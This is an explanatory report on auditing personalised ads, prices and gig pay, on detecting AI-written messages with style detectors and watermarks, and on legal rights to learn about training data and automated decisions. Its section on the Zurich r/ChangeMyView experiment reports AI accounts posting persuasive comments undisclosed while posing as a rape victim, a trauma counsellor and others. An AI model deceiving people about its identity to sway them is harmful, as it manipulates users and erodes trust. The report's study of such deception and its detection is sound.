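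XRay creates a small number of "shadow accounts", gives each a random selection of the user's emails, and records which adverts each account receives. If an advert keeps appearing in accounts that hold a certain email and rarely appears in the others, that email probably triggered it. This avoids testing every combination of emails, which would take more than a million accounts for just 20 emails.

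A few accounts are enough to identify which email an advert targets, because a coincidental match becomes less likely with each account that gets the advert. Suppose each account holds a random half of 50 emails, and ten accounts get the same advert. An unrelated email has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all ten, so the chance that any of the 49 unrelated emails is in all ten is about 5 per cent. Doubling the number of emails roughly doubles this chance, but one more account with the advert halves it. The number of accounts therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of emails. In the Gmail experiments, XRay needed eight accounts to track two emails and 21 to track 51.

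Real adverts don't reach every account that holds the right email, so XRay compares probabilities. For each email, it calculates how likely the observed pattern would be if that email had triggered the advert:

$$P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{email}) = p_{\text{in}}^{\,a}\,(1-p_{\text{in}})^{b}\;p_{\text{out}}^{\,c}\,(1-p_{\text{out}})^{d}$$

Here, $a$ accounts with the email got the advert and $b$ did not, while $c$ accounts without the email got it and $d$ did not. The chance of getting the advert is $p_{\text{in}}$ with the email and $p_{\text{out}}$ without it. XRay compares the result with the probability of the same pattern if the advert were untargeted and every account had the same chance $p_0$ of getting it.

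XRay starts with values of 0.7, 0.01 and 0.1 for these three chances, then adjusts them to fit the data. Suppose five of ten accounts hold an email about debt. Four of those five get a loan advert, and none of the others do. With the starting values, this pattern is about 1,300 times as likely if the email triggered the advert as if the advert was untargeted.

A permutation test on the same ten accounts gives a p-value of 6/252, or 2.4 per cent, which is much weaker evidence. XRay's ratio of about 1,300 is so high because the method assumes that an untargeted advert reaches only one account in ten. If this advert would reach four in ten without targeting, the ratio would fall to 57. XRay estimates these chances from all the adverts together and assumes they are the same for each, so it could overstate the evidence that an unusually common advert was targeted.

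Lécuyer and colleagues first checked XRay on four adverts that they had bought and aimed at keywords such as "falconry" and "steampunk". It matched all four to the right email. They then tested it on a mailbox of 20 emails that attracted 193 different adverts. People, mostly from the project, judged that 121 were targeted, and XRay found 109 of them. With 16 accounts, more than 84 per cent of the links it reported were correct. These figures depend on human guesses about Google's targeting, but XRay did at least as well on Amazon and YouTube, which explain their own recommendations.

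XRay missed more links when several items attracted the same recommendations. On Amazon, with three products from each of six categories, it found only 30 per cent of the true links. This rose to 93 per cent when the researchers had XRay group products that attracted similar recommendations and put each group in the same accounts. However, XRay can then link a recommendation only to a group of products, not to a single product.

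The researchers also wrote emails about sensitive subjects. An advert for shamanic healing over the phone appeared in 16 shadow accounts, all of which contained the email about depression. An email about divorce attracted adverts for wedding ceremonies, apparently because it included the word "marriage". Lécuyer and colleagues chose these as the strongest examples from a small experiment and warn that they can't be sure any particular advert was targeted.

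### Testing a trait

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) describes AdFisher, a tool that tests whether a chosen trait or activity changes the adverts people see. In experiments in May and July 2014, the researchers examined Google's Ad Settings page, where users could view and edit what Google had inferred about them.

AdFisher runs automated browsers with no starting history in blocks of ten on one machine. It gives five randomly chosen browsers in each block the trait being tested, then has all ten collect adverts from the same news site. Because adverts change from day to day, its permutation test shuffles the trait labels only within each block. Ten blocks have about $10^{24}$ possible arrangements, so AdFisher checks a random sample of a million.

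AdFisher also has a safeguard against searching for patterns after the fact. In a typical experiment with 1,000 browsers, it used the adverts shown to 900 of them to train a classifier to guess which group a browser belonged to. It then tested the classifier on the other 100. If the trait made no difference to the adverts, the classifier should have been right about half the time.

In one experiment, the researchers set the gender to female in half the browsers and male in the other half, then had them visit 100 websites about jobs. The classifier guessed the group correctly for 93 per cent of the test browsers, with a p-value below 0.00005 after correction for the five experiments on gender. It relied most on two adverts from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

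The researchers repeated the experiment in July but did not reproduce the result. Google showed the coaching adverts only 48 times, all to male browsers. The classifier was right 55 per cent of the time, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.20). This casts little doubt on the May result, but it shows that an advertising system can change before anyone can check a finding.

Another finding was more stable, with a significant result in all four versions of the experiment. Half the browsers visited 100 websites about substance abuse and then saw adverts for one rehabilitation centre more than 3,300 times, while the other half never saw any. Google's Ad Settings page listed no interests for either group, so a user who checked it would have found no sign that Google was using those visits.

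The experiment shows that the visits caused the adverts, but not that Google had classified anyone as having a drug problem. The centre's own website was probably among the 100 visited, since it was on the list the researchers used, and many companies pay to advertise to people who have visited their site. The job adverts also have several possible explanations. The advertiser may have asked for a male audience, Google's software may have favoured men, or other advertisers may have outbid the coaching service to reach women. Datta and colleagues say they can't determine from outside who was responsible.

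Automated browsers also differ from people. A browser with its gender set to female lacks the years of browsing history a real woman would have, and Google might treat ten browsers on one machine differently from ten households. Finding no difference between automated browsers is therefore weak evidence that ordinary users all see the same thing.

### The same basket at the same time

Real shoppers bring their own histories to a test, but researchers can't randomly assign them an age or income. The Instacart study by Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union instead kept shopping conditions the same and compared what different people saw.

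In September 2025, the researchers ran one test at each of five stores, three Safeways and two Targets. In four of the tests, volunteers across the United States joined a video call and filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items at the same time. They chose pick-up or entered the store's address so that delivery to their homes wouldn't affect the prices. They then sent in screenshots without buying anything. In the fifth test, volunteers did the same together in a conference room. Prices varied in much the same way there, so the volunteers' locations are unlikely to explain the variation.

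Of the 437 volunteers, 193 provided complete and correct records. Some of the others photographed the wrong size of cereal box or couldn't find an item. The researchers found more than one price for 74 per cent of items. For those items, the highest price averaged 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. At a Safeway in Seattle, the whole basket came to $114.34 for some shoppers and $123.93 for others.

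At one Target, nearly all the shoppers fell into seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices. Faulty screenshots or slow app updates would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Instacart also confirmed that it was running price tests, so there is little doubt that the price differences were real.

It is less clear how the app decided who would see which price. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and found only small differences that could have been due to chance. These results fit the company's reply that it assigned customers to test groups at random and used no personal data, but don't prove it. The study had only about 39 usable records per test, so it could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers didn't collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests.

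If Instacart's account is right, the shopper paid more because of a random draw, not because of anything the app knew about her. AI may still have played a part. Instacart bought Eversight in 2022 and advertised Eversight's software as a way to optimise prices with AI, based on experiments with shoppers. The software might therefore set each shopper's price at random during a test, then use AI to learn from the results. You can't tell from screenshots which part of the process used AI.

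The study's best-known figure is that the differences could cost a household about $1,200 a year. Basket totals varied by about 7 per cent on average, and Instacart estimates that four adults spend $17,424 a year on groceries, so the calculation is

$$0.07 \times \$17{,}424 \approx \$1{,}220$$

The $1,200 estimate assumes that the household buys all its groceries through Instacart and that five baskets at two chains are typical. It also seems to compare the highest totals with the lowest, and in the figures Groundwork Collaborative quotes for each store, the highest was 4 to 8 per cent above the lowest. A household would lose that much only if it always paid roughly the highest total instead of the lowest. If Instacart drew new groups for each test, high and low totals would partly cancel out over a year.

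On 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the study came out, Instacart said it was ending all tests of item prices. Fortune reported that the company had offered the tests to retailers since 2023 and would not say how many customers they had affected. But in August 2026, Consumer Reports said that Instacart still let retailers and food brands test different promotions and discounts on customers. In the study, for example, every shopper at one store saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

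### Pooling workers' records

A screenshot captures a single moment, but workers who receive jobs and pay through an app build up years of records, which researchers can combine to look for changes over time. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combines the records of 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers got these records by using their legal right to a copy of their data, with help from the non-profit Worker Info Exchange.

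The drivers wanted to know what had happened since Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", starting in London in February 2023. Before then, Uber took a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25 per cent. Under the new system, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately, according to factors that Uber only partly discloses. Drivers can't see the fare for each trip, and Uber bars them from asking passengers.

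The data Uber sent did include the fares, but no number linking a fare to the payment to the driver. The researchers matched the two by timestamp and calculated Uber's share of each fare. The average share was still 25 per cent, which supports Uber's statement that its cut had stayed stable. But the median had risen to 29 per cent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips than on cheaper ones.

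Hourly pay depends on whether waiting time counts as work, as a British employment tribunal ruled that it does.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures don't deduct fuel, insurance or other costs. Some of the change could come from drivers joining or leaving, so the researchers also looked at 114 drivers with records from both years. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

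The paper also argues, less convincingly, that pay became less predictable. The researchers trained a model to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 details, such as its distance and time of day. A model trained on trips from 2022 failed completely on trips from 2023. But a model trained on trips from 2019 explained 83 per cent of the variation in pay in 2024, nearly as much as one trained on trips from 2023. If dynamic pricing had made the older patterns useless, the 2019 model should have failed too. Uber changed how it recorded fares in 2022, which may explain part of the 2022 model's failure.

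Uber's share was fixed before dynamic pricing, so its variation from trip to trip clearly comes from the new system. The fall in pay is harder to attribute. Some drivers said that Uber had recently taken on many more drivers, which would also lengthen waiting times, and passenger demand and traffic may have changed. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these causes. A comparison with cities that switched later might have helped, but Uber didn't publish the dates of the switch and most of the drivers worked in London.

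The drivers were also a tiny fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in the country, and they were volunteers, so people with complaints about Uber may have been more likely to sign up. But these limitations affect the estimate of average pay more than the finding that Uber took more than half the fare on some trips.

### When the conditions won't hold still

Groceries are fairly easy to compare because the product stays the same for an hour, but prices for car rides can change within minutes as demand shifts. A more recent Consumer Reports investigation found that Uber and Lyft routinely charged customers significantly different prices for the same journey. It compared prices that the apps gave within minutes, and often seconds, of each other. The closer together the requests, the less likely a change in demand explains the difference in price.

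Even if two simultaneous requests return different results, that doesn't show that the company used personal data. James (2026) makes this point in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, about an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. To show that personal data caused the difference, outsiders would have to randomly vary one piece of a customer's data and repeat the comparison many times. They can do this with a browser setting, but it is hard with a real purchase history built up over years.

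A regulator can ask the company instead. In December 2025, the FTC demanded details of Instacart's Eversight software (Vimal, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*). On 28 October 2026, it sent orders to nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Lyft, Walmart and three airlines, to find out what data and tools they use to adjust customers' prices and gig workers' pay (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The companies have 45 days from receiving the orders to reply, so the first answers should arrive around mid-December. The FTC has not said when it will publish its findings.

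It is harder for a job applicant to find out than for a shopper, because the applicant can submit only one application. Researchers could send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's age. With enough pairs, they could show that older applicants get fewer interviews, but a prejudiced recruiter and a biased program would produce the same pattern. To find out whether software scored his own application, the applicant would need records from the employer or its software supplier.

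## How can you tell that a message came from an AI?

You usually can't tell from one message. Detection software relies on how a text reads and is often wrong about short texts. Few people have access to the tools that check for the hidden marks AI companies now add. In the best-known case of undisclosed AI messages, forum users found out only because the people responsible told the moderators.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

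On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. According to their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to a post, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. For some posts, the researchers first used a model to guess the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

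*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counted 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in the archive that the moderators later released. The Decoder reported 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas. The archive may lack some deleted comments. In 43 per cent of the archived comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own. According to the moderators' announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

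The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This is weak evidence that nobody suspected anything. The moderators had to assure users that the forum's Rule 3 would not stop them from discussing the fake accounts, which suggests that people normally avoided such accusations in public. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts by the time of the announcement, and only 13 were still active. Its chief legal officer later said that the company had detected many of them (Deccan Herald, 2025). Reddit can see login and posting patterns that ordinary users can't.

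The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, as a planned step in the study. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply, and told users on 26 April. The moderators also listed the study's active accounts, so anyone who had argued with one could recognise its name.

Accounts of the study's approval are hard to reconcile. According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The moderators say the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. They also say the university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and would not block publication. The researchers then decided not to publish.

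### Judging a text by its style

Many detectors, like membership inference, use the probabilities a language model assigns to words. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat text that a model can easily predict as probably machine-written. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Both kinds can mistake a person's plain, predictable writing for a machine's.

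Detectors are especially likely to mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After an AI reworked the essays, the average fell to 11.6 per cent. Detectors have changed since then, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

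Newer commercial detectors seem to do much better on whole essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. But GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the study accepted less confident verdicts and also counted the "mixed" label, which both products use for text that seems partly AI-written. The study couldn't measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

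*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), however, reports high false positive rates even for Pangram. The two findings may be compatible, because the second paper also tried definitions of "AI-generated" that don't depend on how a text was produced. Under those definitions, a flag could count as an error even if an AI had helped write the text.

Messages are usually shorter than essays, which makes errors more likely. A typical detector averages a score over all the tokens in a text, and an average over fewer tokens varies more by chance. Suppose the cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations above the average for human text, which gives a false positive rate of 1 per cent. For texts a quarter as long, the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same cut-off is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average:

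$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi\left(2.33 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}}\right) \approx 12.2\%$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The calculation assumes that short and long human texts have the same average score, which isn't always true. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set cut-offs for a false positive rate of 5 per cent on texts of 200 tokens, then applied them to texts of 10 tokens. The Binoculars detector wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the human texts. A plain log-likelihood test flagged only 1 per cent, because its average score shifted in the opposite direction.

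Setting a separate cut-off for each text length brought the rate back to 5 per cent, but none of the three detectors in the study caught as many as 80 per cent of the AI texts at any length from 10 to 200 tokens.

Editing can also mislead a detector. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), detectors set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human texts flagged up to 20 per cent of them once the texts had been paraphrased. A second detector helps less than you might expect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that AI texts that are easy for one detector to recognise tend to be easy for another, so if one detector misses an AI-written comment, the other is more likely to miss it too.

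### One thread, one inbox

The Zurich accounts posted about one comment per thread. Suppose a thread has 100 comments, one of them by an AI, and you run a detector with a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. That is better than any of the three detectors managed on texts of up to 200 tokens. It will flag about five human commenters, and it has a four in five chance of flagging the AI:

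$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 14\%$$

About six out of seven accusations would be wrong. If the false positive rate were 1 per cent and the detector still caught 80 per cent of AI comments, slightly more than half of the accusations would be wrong.

By contrast, if an AI wrote 80 of 100 long marketing emails in your inbox, the first detector would correctly flag 64 and wrongly flag one. But even without the detector, you would have good reason to suspect any of them.

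Testing a whole account is more useful than testing a single comment. The Zurich accounts posted about 46 comments each. With a false positive rate of 5 per cent, a detector would flag about two of a typical person's 46 comments. If it caught only half of an AI's comments, it would flag 23. But this comparison is reliable only if the errors are independent, and a detector that misjudges one comment by a non-native speaker will probably misjudge many of the others. Comments the same person wrote before chatbots existed would be a good check, but a new account has none.

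### Marks that the AI company adds

A watermark doesn't depend on whether the style looks human. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, the technique that TRACE uses to mark training data. Where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, for example, a secret key helps determine which word the model uses. Over a long passage, a person's own words would match the key only by chance, even if their style is very predictable.

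You can detect a watermark only if the text is long enough and left the model some choice of words. A factual statement with only one right answer has little room for a mark, and so does a person's letter in which an AI corrected a few commas. You also need the detector of the company whose AI you suspect, since each company has its own key. According to Information Age, Google already marks most of its AI-generated text.

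Most readers can't access a text detector. Anthropic limits its own to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, plus some businesses that need to check their own Claude output, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anyone can use its free checker for pictures and other files, which looks for a signed label in the file. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content, which Anthropic has signed, also restricts watermark checks on ordinary text to specialists because it treats these checks as less reliable, the law firm PLMJ reports.

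If a check finds no mark, the message may still be AI-written. It may come from another company's model or an older one, or someone may have rewritten it. The Zurich researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so a reader would have needed to check for marks from three companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet isn't on Anthropic's list of marked models, and anyone who runs Llama on their own computers can leave out any watermark.

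Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a message is AI-written, and the only detector you can use finds a mark in 30 per cent of AI-written messages. If it finds no mark in this message, the probability falls only to 41 per cent.

A watermark is much stronger evidence that an AI was involved, but it doesn't show that the AI was the author. Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a woman writes a letter in Polish and has Claude translate it, the translation will be watermarked even though the thoughts in it are her own.

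### When someone has to tell you

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies and other organisations to disclose some uses of AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four duties, three of which concern messages and other content.

| Situation | Who has to act | What they have to do | Applies from |
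|---|---|---|---|
| A person interacts directly with an AI system | The system's provider | Make sure the person is told, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| A system generates text, pictures, sound or video | The system's provider | Add a mark that software can detect | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| An organisation publishes a deepfake, or AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | The organisation using the system | Disclose that the content is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

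A further deadline, 2 February 2027, covers making the companies' watermark detectors work together, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Much everyday correspondence falls outside the rules on visible disclosure. If a recruiter sends a rejection email written by a chatbot, the applicant isn't interacting with the chatbot and nobody has published the text. The email might carry a hidden mark, but the code of practice requires watermarks only in text longer than 200 tokens, as Freshfields, another law firm, notes. That is roughly 150 words, and many rejections are shorter. A neighbour who uses a chatbot to write you a personal email doesn't have to tell you either.

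The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI covers bots on social networks, which the law firm William Fry lists among the Commission's examples. A platform that only hosts the bot's comments isn't responsible under Article 50. It is less clear whether the duty would cover another experiment like the one in Zurich, because the Act excludes some systems built solely for scientific research.

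Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026). So far, the public evidence of compliance comes mostly from the companies themselves. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Signing shows an intention to comply, but there are no common benchmarks for the marks yet, so companies test their own marks. By early December, Anthropic had listed text watermarks for its current Claude models. It warned that six older models may not reliably add the mark if a programmer changes certain settings.

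American rules vary by state. California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, as passed forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah's law, which took effect in May 2024, requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI if a customer asks. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that a reasonable customer could mistake for a person. None of these laws was written for a case like r/ChangeMyView, where the accounts sold nothing and mostly argued about opinions rather than how to vote.

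## What can you demand to be told?

You can usually demand more about a decision than about training data. If a lender in the EU automatically rejects your application, it has to explain how it used your data. But outside a lawsuit, no rule in the EU or California requires a developer to tell a novelist whether it trained a model on her book. Developers have to publish general descriptions of their training data, but these needn't name individual works. Even with a decision, you often won't know to ask unless you already suspect that software was involved.

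### Searching published collections

Some collections of training data are public, so anyone can search them without asking a developer. In 2022 the company Spawning launched Have I Been Trained, a website that searches the 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B, the image list used to train Stable Diffusion. A Californian artist known as Lapine searched it with a photograph of herself and found two pictures of her face that her doctor had taken for her medical file in 2013. A statistical test on an image generator probably couldn't have given her such clear evidence.

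Similar tools exist for text. In 2023 the *Washington Post* published one for looking up websites in C4, a large collection of web pages that Google compiled. *The Atlantic* has made several for looking up pirated books, and AI2 lets people trace the output of its OLMo models to matching documents in the training data.

As with *The Atlantic*'s LibGen tool, a match shows only what a developer could have used. LAION-5B also lists the web addresses of pictures rather than the pictures themselves, so a photograph may have disappeared from its address before the developer tried to download it. Finding no match tells you little about commercial models, because their developers now rarely name the collections they use. Meta's paper on Llama 2, unlike its paper on the first Llama model, mentioned only a mix of publicly available sources.

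### Asking a company for your data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation whether it is using personal data about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply, or three if the request is complex. If it is using their data, it has to give them a copy and explain why it uses the data, who receives it and, if known, where it came from. This right is more useful to a patient asking about medical records than to a novelist asking about a book, because most of a novel isn't information about its author.

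Access requests work best when a company files its records under a person's name or account. The Uber drivers obtained years of trip data from records filed this way. Training data isn't organized like that, so a developer can reply that it can't tell which passages are about the person asking. The GDPR then excuses it from providing a copy unless the person supplies details that let it find them. A request that lists exact web pages should therefore be harder to refuse than one that gives only a common name.

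In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator about OpenAI's reply to a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI had not said what data it held on the person or where the data came from.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives Californians a similar "right to know", and companies have 45 days to respond. Researchers at UCLA, USC and NYU tested it by asking seven companies for all data about the researchers that had gone into training or improving generative AI. Melodi Dincer of UCLA and colleagues described the replies in a letter to the state's privacy agency in August 2024.

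| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Directions to order history, the privacy policy and a page for requesting account data |
| Anthropic | Confirmation of receipt, with a note that it might verify the researcher's identity |
| Google | Confirmation of receipt |
| Inflection AI | A referral to the privacy policy for one researcher; an instruction to type a command to its chatbot for another |
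| Meta | A request for examples of its models' output that contained the researcher's personal information |
| Microsoft | Two spreadsheets of product use and searches |
| OpenAI | Automated instructions for exporting chats, deleting an account and correcting data |

Jaiyesimi and Wang point out in *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* that none of the replies addressed the request for training data. Microsoft's spreadsheets had empty columns for latitude and longitude, and no explanation of whether the company had trained anything on the searches.

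Meta asked the researcher to provide the evidence she was looking for. That requirement would also exclude most people whose data a model was trained on, since models reproduce very little of their training text.

The test was small, and it doesn't show that the companies broke the law. The letter itself asked the agency to confirm that the CCPA covers training data. Coverage is uncertain partly because the Act excludes "publicly available" information, which may include much of what a developer collects from the open web. California has since settled part of the question with an amendment, in force since January 2025, which makes clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. A developer can therefore no longer argue that a model's weights fall outside the Act just because they are numbers.

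People's data can also reach developers through data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers’ CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025) studied all 543 brokers then on California's official register. Only 57 per cent responded to the researchers' requests, according to the Daily Journal's *Data brokers violate California privacy law, UC Irvine study finds* (2025).

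Since 2026, brokers have also had to tell the state whether they sold data to developers of generative AI. Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* reports that more than 30 have disclosed such sales and warns that brokers' disclosures are far from complete. A Californian could use the register to decide which brokers to ask, but it doesn't show whose data a broker sold.

### What developers have to publish

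The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Developers do not have to disclose "the specific data and works used to train the model", because the Act requires only a summary. How much they must disclose depends on where the data came from.

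| Source of the data | What the summary has to include |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name of each and a link, or a description if there is no link |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for what types of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer scraped | The top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content; less for small companies |
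| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services |

A novelist could easily find nothing useful in such a summary. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type that the developer used. Books3 contains roughly 100 gigabytes of text, so a developer that used more than about 3.3 terabytes of public text could include all of Books3 without naming it. The list of websites might not help a blogger either. A developer that scraped 10 million domains would list one million of them, and a personal blog would probably be among the other nine million.

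For websites that aren't on the list, the Commission recommends that developers tell copyright owners on request whether they scraped a particular domain and used its content. This would answer the blogger's question, but developers don't have to do it. The summary doesn't have to cover pages that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly. A developer that hasn't can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the office will not check whether the developer used a particular work. A copyright owner who thinks a summary omits her book has to go to mediation or court.

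The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, although the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change this deadline. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively until 12 January 2026 and found only five summaries. None came from a major developer, though many major developers had released updated models by then. That count predates enforcement, so more summaries may have appeared since.

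California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to document their training data on their websites, according to the IAPP's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Tracker*. The law covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including their sources or owners and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. A developer can state that its data includes copyrighted works without naming any of them. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

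Both sets of documents are more useful for choosing what to investigate than for proving that a developer used particular data. If a summary names a public dataset, the novelist can search that dataset for her book. The itemised list that the European Parliament wants, together with a presumption of use, would make that search unnecessary.

### Asking about a decision

The main rights to an explanation differ in the decisions they cover and in when they start.

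| Law | Decisions it covers | What the organisation has to disclose | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | How it used the person's data to reach the result | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 or December 2027 (unclear) |
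| US credit and consumer-report laws | Credit refusals; job rejections based on a consumer report | The main reasons for refusing credit; the report used against a job applicant | Already in force |
| California's automated-decision rules | Decisions about work, credit, housing, education or healthcare with no real human involvement | The system's logic and the outcome for the person | January 2027 |

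The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened the GDPR right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached the result. On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that a company in this position must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how.

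A company can't satisfy the requirement by handing over a complicated formula, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that the company could explain how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different. A company also can't refuse just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

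The right still depends on the decision being fully automated. An employer could say that a recruiter read the score and made the choice. The Court's earlier ruling in *SCHUFA* (December 2023) limits this defence. The Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could help a job applicant whose employer almost always follows a software company's ranking, but the applicant would need evidence that the employer does so.

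Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem because it covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person makes them. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system, according to RGPD's online copy, *Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

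An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questions how much this adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but argues it can still be useful. It seems most likely to help with decisions that involve both software and a person.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 appears to apply already, though its start date is unclear. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027 but didn't mention Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates.

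But the postponed rules include the ones that define a high-risk system, so an employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The duty to tell people that an organisation is using such a system on them has moved to the same date, so an applicant may have a right to an explanation without being told that the system was used.

Under the amended Act, the rules cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer that keeps an old screening tool might therefore never have to explain it under Article 86. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

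In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit has to give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Job applicants have a comparable right only if the employer used a "consumer report", such as a background check by an outside company. The employer must get the applicant's permission before obtaining the report and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can then dispute any errors. These duties normally don't apply if the employer scores applications with its own software.

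California's new rules cover job applicants more directly. The state finalised them in 2025 (Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass, *2025 Mid-Year Privacy Report*, 2025), and businesses already using automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people before using the technology and, on request, explain how it processed their data and what the outcome was. The rules don't apply if a person who understands the software's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, but an applicant can't tell from a rejection email whether this happened.

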